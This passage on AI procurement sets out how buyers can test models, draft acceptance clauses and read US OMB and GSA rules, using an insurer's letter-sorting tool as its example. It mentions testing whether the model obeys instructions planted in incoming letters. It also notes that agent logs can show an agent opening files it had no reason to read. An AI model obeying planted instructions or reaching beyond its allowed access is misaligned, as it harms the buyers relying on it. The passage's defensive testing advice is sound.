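The best argument for making buyers test models themselves is that nobody else has their cases, staff and working methods. A single national test could have shown that the second version of Epic's sepsis model was good, but not that Michigan needed a much lower alert threshold than Emory.

Some questions have the same answer for every buyer, such as whether a vendor's score is reproducible or how often a model follows hidden instructions. Fifty buyers gain little by each answering these separately, so it makes sense for vendors to pay for a shared test through a neutral body. A shared test could also spare some buyers a full test of their own. In the hospital's example, a tool that passes a shared test has a 4.5% chance of being bad, down from 30%. That is well below the 15% at which the hospital's own 600-case test becomes worthwhile.

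That holds only if the shared result applies to the hospital's own patients. Suppose one in five tools that pass the shared test fail locally, perhaps because a hospital's doctors write notes in an unusual style. The chance of a bad tool is then above 20%, and the full local test is again worth its $18,000. A hospital that isn't sure which situation it is in could start by testing the tool on 100 of its own cases, for $3,000, and pay for the other 500 only if the results look noticeably worse than the shared ones. It would have to set the pass rule for both stages in advance.

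## What do contracts and laws require of vendors and buyers?

A contract can give a buyer the right to test a product and refuse it, or take that right away. Private buyers mostly get the rights they negotiate. US federal agencies have to test AI before using it for important decisions, and their contracts must let them keep testing it afterwards.

Ho and colleagues describe how an AI startup invited a prominent law school to become one of its first academic customers. The draft licence prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school had experts in AI governance and contracts, yet the ban was removed only in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that the school may have had more bargaining power than it expected, or that the vendor included the clause by default. A buyer that finds such a clause should ask for its removal, because the vendor may not care much about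 keeping it.

### Clauses that shift the burden

A ban on testing leaves the buyer with only the vendor's figures. A ban on publishing results harms the buyer less, but it stops other buyers from learning from the test. Vendors have a reasonable argument for some control, since even professional testers sometimes connect a model badly and report a score that is too low. One compromise is to let the buyer publish after the vendor has had 30 days to check the setup. The insurer should at least keep the right to show its results to auditors, regulators and any outside tester it hires.

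Disclaimers are easier to overlook. Suppose the contract for Rowan states that answers may be wrong, that the insurer is responsible for checking them, and that the written contract is the whole agreement. The insurer would then have trouble holding the vendor to the 88% in its brochure. Copying the 88% into the contract wouldn't help much, because it is a benchmark score. The insurer needs a performance warranty that promises results on its own letters.

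A contract may give the buyer ten days to object and treat silence, or the first live use, as acceptance. The insurer should finish the answer key before that period starts, because two handlers who each go through 1,000 letters at two minutes a letter need about 33 hours apiece, nearly a working week.

None of this helps the insurer much if it can't end the contract. Besides an exit clause like the one Norway's health directorate suggests, the insurer would want the vendor to refund its fees, delete its letters and promise not to train on them.

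### An acceptance clause for the insurer

The insurer's contract with Rowan's vendor could contain these terms:

1. **Test.** The insurer draws 1,000 letters at random from the past year's post, one per claim, and adds 555 letters with planted instructions. The vendor sees neither set beforehand. Both sides sign the scoring guide.
2. **Threshold.** Rowan must sort at least 787 of the 1,000 letters correctly and obey no more than one planted instruction.
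3. **Tester.** The insurer runs the test through the live endpoint, with settings the vendor has recommended in writing. The vendor may inspect 50 of the letters marked wrong, and an outside claims expert settles disputes. The insurer retires every letter it shows.
4. **Pilot.** Handlers use Rowan for 20 working days, and the software hides its suggestion on a random 5% of letters. Colleagues grade 2,000 letters from each group without knowing which is which. The share that reach the right team must be at least 3 points higher with the suggestion.
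5. **Failure.** The vendor may fix the product and repeat the letter test once, on new letters. If Rowan fails again, or fails the pilot, the insurer can leave with a full refund.
6. **Acceptance.** Only a written notice from the insurer counts.

The mark of 787 is higher than the 783 suggested earlier for a single attempt because this vendor gets two. A model whose true rate is 76% has about a 2.5% chance of reaching 787 on each attempt, or 5% over both. The arrangement also helps the vendor, because a model that is right 80% of the time has a 92% chance of passing a single sorting test with a mark of 783, but a 98% chance of passing at least one of two tests with a mark of 787. The insurer pays about £1,700 for a second answer key only if the first attempt fails. Using 555 planted letters also limits the risk of accepting a model that obeys 1% of such instructions to about 5% over two attempts.

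The pilot rule sets the same bar as the insurer's original one, since 83% is 3 points above the handlers' usual 80%. But the pilot rule compares letters from the same weeks, so the vendor gets no credit if handlers work more carefully because their managers are watching. A product that adds 6 points would pass more than 99% of the time, while one that adds 1 point, as Larch did, would pass about 5% of the time. Grading the 4,000 letters costs about £6,700, which is a lot for a pilot but little compared with the price of a multi-year contract.

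Acceptance covers only the product as it was on the day of the test. The vendor could also warrant that Rowan will keep sorting at least 76% of letters correctly after that. The insurer already grades 200 fresh letters a month, so it could claim a breach if Rowan sorts fewer than 456 of a quarter's 600 correctly. If Rowan's accuracy stays at 81%, chance alone would trigger a claim in fewer than 1 in 1,000 quarters. If it fell to 74%, the insurer would have a claim in about 86% of quarters. The vendor could fairly ask for an exception when Rowan's score on the insurer's fixed set of letters hasn't changed, because the cause is then probably a change in the letters the insurer receives.

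A small broker won't get all of this from a large vendor, and may not be able to afford the tests. It could settle for permission to test and the right to cancel the contract within the first two months.

### What US agencies must do before they use AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, issued two memos on AI in April 2025. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to public services. A tool can count as high-impact even if an official reviews every decision.

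Agencies must test high-impact AI before they deploy it, in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use. They must also write an impact assessment that compares the tool with the existing process. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the tool checks the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. Agencies had until early April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

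The memo gives agencies a lot of discretion. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would raise the overall risk or interfere with critical work, though the agency must normally publish a summary of the waiver. Most importantly, OMB sets no pass mark. Agencies need a plan to stop using AI that doesn't perform at an appropriate level, but each agency decides what level is appropriate. An agency could therefore test a tool, get a poor result and sign the contract anyway. For the testing to work as an acceptance test, the agency has to write down its own threshold before it sees the results.

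### What agencies must put in their contracts

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers government purchases of AI. Since the end of September 2025, it has applied to contracts from new calls for bids and to renewals of existing contracts. It exempts common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, but probably not a word processor bought mainly for its AI.

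Agencies must test the products on offer before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". Their contracts must then allow regular checks, for example every three or six months. OMB's rules for those checks are close to what a careful private buyer would want:

- The agency chooses the test data, which should resemble the real work as closely as possible and stay hidden from the vendor.
- The vendor must give the agency enough access and time to finish an independent evaluation.
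- If the agency lets the vendor run the test instead, it must watch closely and ask for enough detail to verify or reproduce the results, if practicable.
- The contract must describe how the vendor tests its product, and can't stop the agency from sharing the results internally.
- The vendor can't use the agency's non-public data to train commercial models without explicit consent.

M-25-21 permits an agency without access to a model to send its evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back, but the vendor would then have the test cases that M-25-22 advises the agency to hide. An agency that has no other way to test should replace those cases with new ones before the next check.

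OMB encourages but does not require some of the most useful contract terms. Agencies may require a new version to meet a performance standard before the vendor switches to it, or make the vendor go back to the old version if the new one falls short. They may also tie payment to results.

Older purchasing rules also help. Ho and colleagues point to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchases. It lets agencies ask for "first article testing", in which the supplier delivers an initial example and the agency tests it before committing to the full order. The regulation also makes contractors keep evidence that their goods or services meet the contract's quality requirements, and hand it over when the agency asks. Ho and colleagues argue that this puts the burden of proof on the vendor, which suits agencies with few testers of their own.

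First-article testing suits machine parts better than AI services. If the first valve off a production line is good, later ones probably are too, but a vendor can replace the model behind an AI service overnight. An agency would have to treat each new version as a new first article. It should also check the current wording, because the General Services Administration (GSA) has used an overhauled text for that part of the regulation since November 2025.

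A newer memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to change their policies so that contracts for language models require compliance with those principles. Users must also have a way to report answers that violate them. The memo expires two years after its release unless OMB extends it. GSA's June draft of its own AI clause is an example of what such terms can include. It required a model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, acknowledge uncertainty and stay politically neutral, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). These requirements don't cover how well a model does a specific job, such as processing claims, so an agency needs to test that separately.

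### The GSA clause

GSA negotiates contracts that the whole government can buy from. In September 2026 it finished a standard clause for language models. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the clause includes some changes that industry groups requested and took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from the usual rules, which allowed immediate use before formal rulemaking. The wording could therefore still change.

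According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. It doesn't apply if the contractor uses a model only in its internal systems. The clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those people accept by clicking a button, so a vendor probably couldn't use its online terms to forbid tests that the clause allows.

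Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, picks out the terms that private buyers might copy. They go further than OMB's memo on what happens when a model changes:

| | OMB's purchasing memo | GSA's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own tests | Vendor must provide access and time | Government may run automated benchmarks on the system as its staff use it; vendor makes best efforts to provide the tools |
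| New model version | Agencies may require it to meet a standard first | Vendor makes reasonable efforts to offer old and new side by side, for at least 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor) |
| Model gets worse | Agencies may require the vendor to monitor and fix it | Vendor reports a material decline within 7 days of identifying it |
| End of contract | Vendor helps the agency move its data elsewhere | Vendor deletes government data and custom models, and documents the deletion |

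The evaluation periods are short, though. The insurer could fit its letter test into 30 days, but its pilot takes four weeks and would leave almost no time for anything else. With a minor version, it would have to skip the pilot. A buyer that needs both a test and a pilot should ask for 60 days. Zava points out that an evaluation period is "just a countdown" for a buyer with no test of its own, so the buyer should also have an answer key ready.

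The qualifiers weaken the clause further. A vendor that makes reasonable efforts and still can't offer both versions has complied. The seven-day deadline for reporting a decline starts only when the vendor identifies it, and Anthropic took weeks to trace the faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. GSA's June draft, by contrast, called for 30 days' notice before planned material changes. The insurer's weekly test would catch a large decline even if the vendor hadn't noticed it.

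Many buyers get a model through another company, which doesn't control when the developer retires it. When a third party is withdrawing the model, GSA's clause requires the contractor to tell the government within five business days of hearing about it, and to make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. A buyer's real notice period therefore depends on the developer. Zava gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire the model 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation tool to shut down on the retirement date, so a buyer using both would have had to replace them at the same time.

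For agents, the clause calls for a summary of the steps the system recorded, the sources it consulted and the models it passed work to. The clause includes a warning that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but it can show that an agent opened a file it had no reason to read, or that a fallback model wrote the answer. The duty covers only what the system already records, so Zava suggests pulling one of these summaries during the pilot to see what is missing.

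### A mandate without independence or money

Ho and colleagues argue that US law already gives agencies the authority and the duty to evaluate AI properly. Besides the OMB memos and the purchasing rules, they rely on two general laws. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and measure their results. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to plan evaluations of their programmes, which could include evaluating a high-stakes AI tool, perhaps with a randomised trial like Colorado's. Ho and colleagues argue that agencies lack evaluators who are independent of the people running the system, and the money to pay them.

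There is strong evidence that agencies lack money and staff for evaluation. The commission behind the Evidence Act recommended letting agencies set aside a small share of programme budgets for evaluation, but Congress told them to use existing procedures instead. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications in 2024 that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition and traveller screening, and its evaluation plan for 2025 mentions none of them. The Department of Labor's plan for 2023–24 listed 26 evaluation projects, while its plan for 2026 lists two. The government has also closed a GSA team that had completed more than 120 evaluations for agencies since 2015.

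Agencies that do measure performance often choose measures that make them look good. Customs and Border Protection uses software that picks out travellers and cargo as possible threats. In a published business case, the Department of Homeland Security reported beating its target on every measure, including the system's uptime and the value of narcotics seized. It did not report how often the software flagged innocent people. The Social Security Administration set a target of 164 days for processing disability claims in 2023 but took 218 days, so it relaxed the 2025 target to 215. It hopes automation will shorten the wait, but its plan hardly covers how accurate the automated steps are.

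This second group of examples creates a problem for Ho and colleagues' argument. If agencies can choose their own measures and loosen their own targets, more money might just pay for more flattering reports. They acknowledge this danger and reply that the result depends on whether the design includes specific outcomes, access for independent testers, and real consequences for vendors that refuse evaluation or fail. They are right, but current law provides little of this. For example, the independent reviewer in M-25-21 works for the agency that wants to use the tool.

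The duty is also less secure than it sounds. The general laws let each agency decide what to evaluate, and the AI-specific rules are memos that a new administration can withdraw. In 2025, OMB replaced its 2024 memo on buying AI after little more than six months. Existing law clearly permits good testing but requires much less of it.

Ho and colleagues suggest that Congress or OMB could declare bans on testing unenforceable in government contracts for AI that affects people's rights or safety, as existing rules already do for some promises to cover a vendor's legal costs. OMB could also confirm that sharing results "internally" includes sharing them with outside evaluators the agency has hired. Both changes would cost little, and the first would help agencies that overlook a clause, as the law school nearly did. To fund evaluations, Ho and colleagues propose a charitable fund and an independent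 nonprofit modelled on MDRC, which has run trials of social programmes since the 1970s. Agencies could also borrow academics on temporary assignments.

Private buyers have no equivalent of OMB to set their contract terms. Ho and colleagues advise them to reject terms that ban testing, insist on the right to bring in outside evaluators, and treat the vendor's test suites and error analyses as part of what they are paying for.

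### Can punishing false claims replace testing?

Heavy penalties for false performance claims would discourage vendors from inventing results. They would help small buyers most, since those buyers can't afford to check the claims themselves. But a vendor can mislead a buyer without making a false claim, so a buyer could still be misled if it relied on published scores and skipped its own test.

Only 2 points of Larch's 10-point gap came from the vendor's own test, and a regulator would probably not punish a difference that small. The other 8 came from the insurer's settings, letters and handlers, and the vendor had made no claims about those.

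Enforcement also comes late, because someone first has to notice that a product performs badly, gather evidence and persuade a regulator to act. By then a hospital may have used it on thousands of patients, and a fine paid to the government doesn't compensate the hospital.

A warranty about the buyer's own cases covers more of the gap, and the buyer can act on it without waiting for a regulator. But the insurer can't prove that Rowan has fallen below 76% unless someone has graded the letters.
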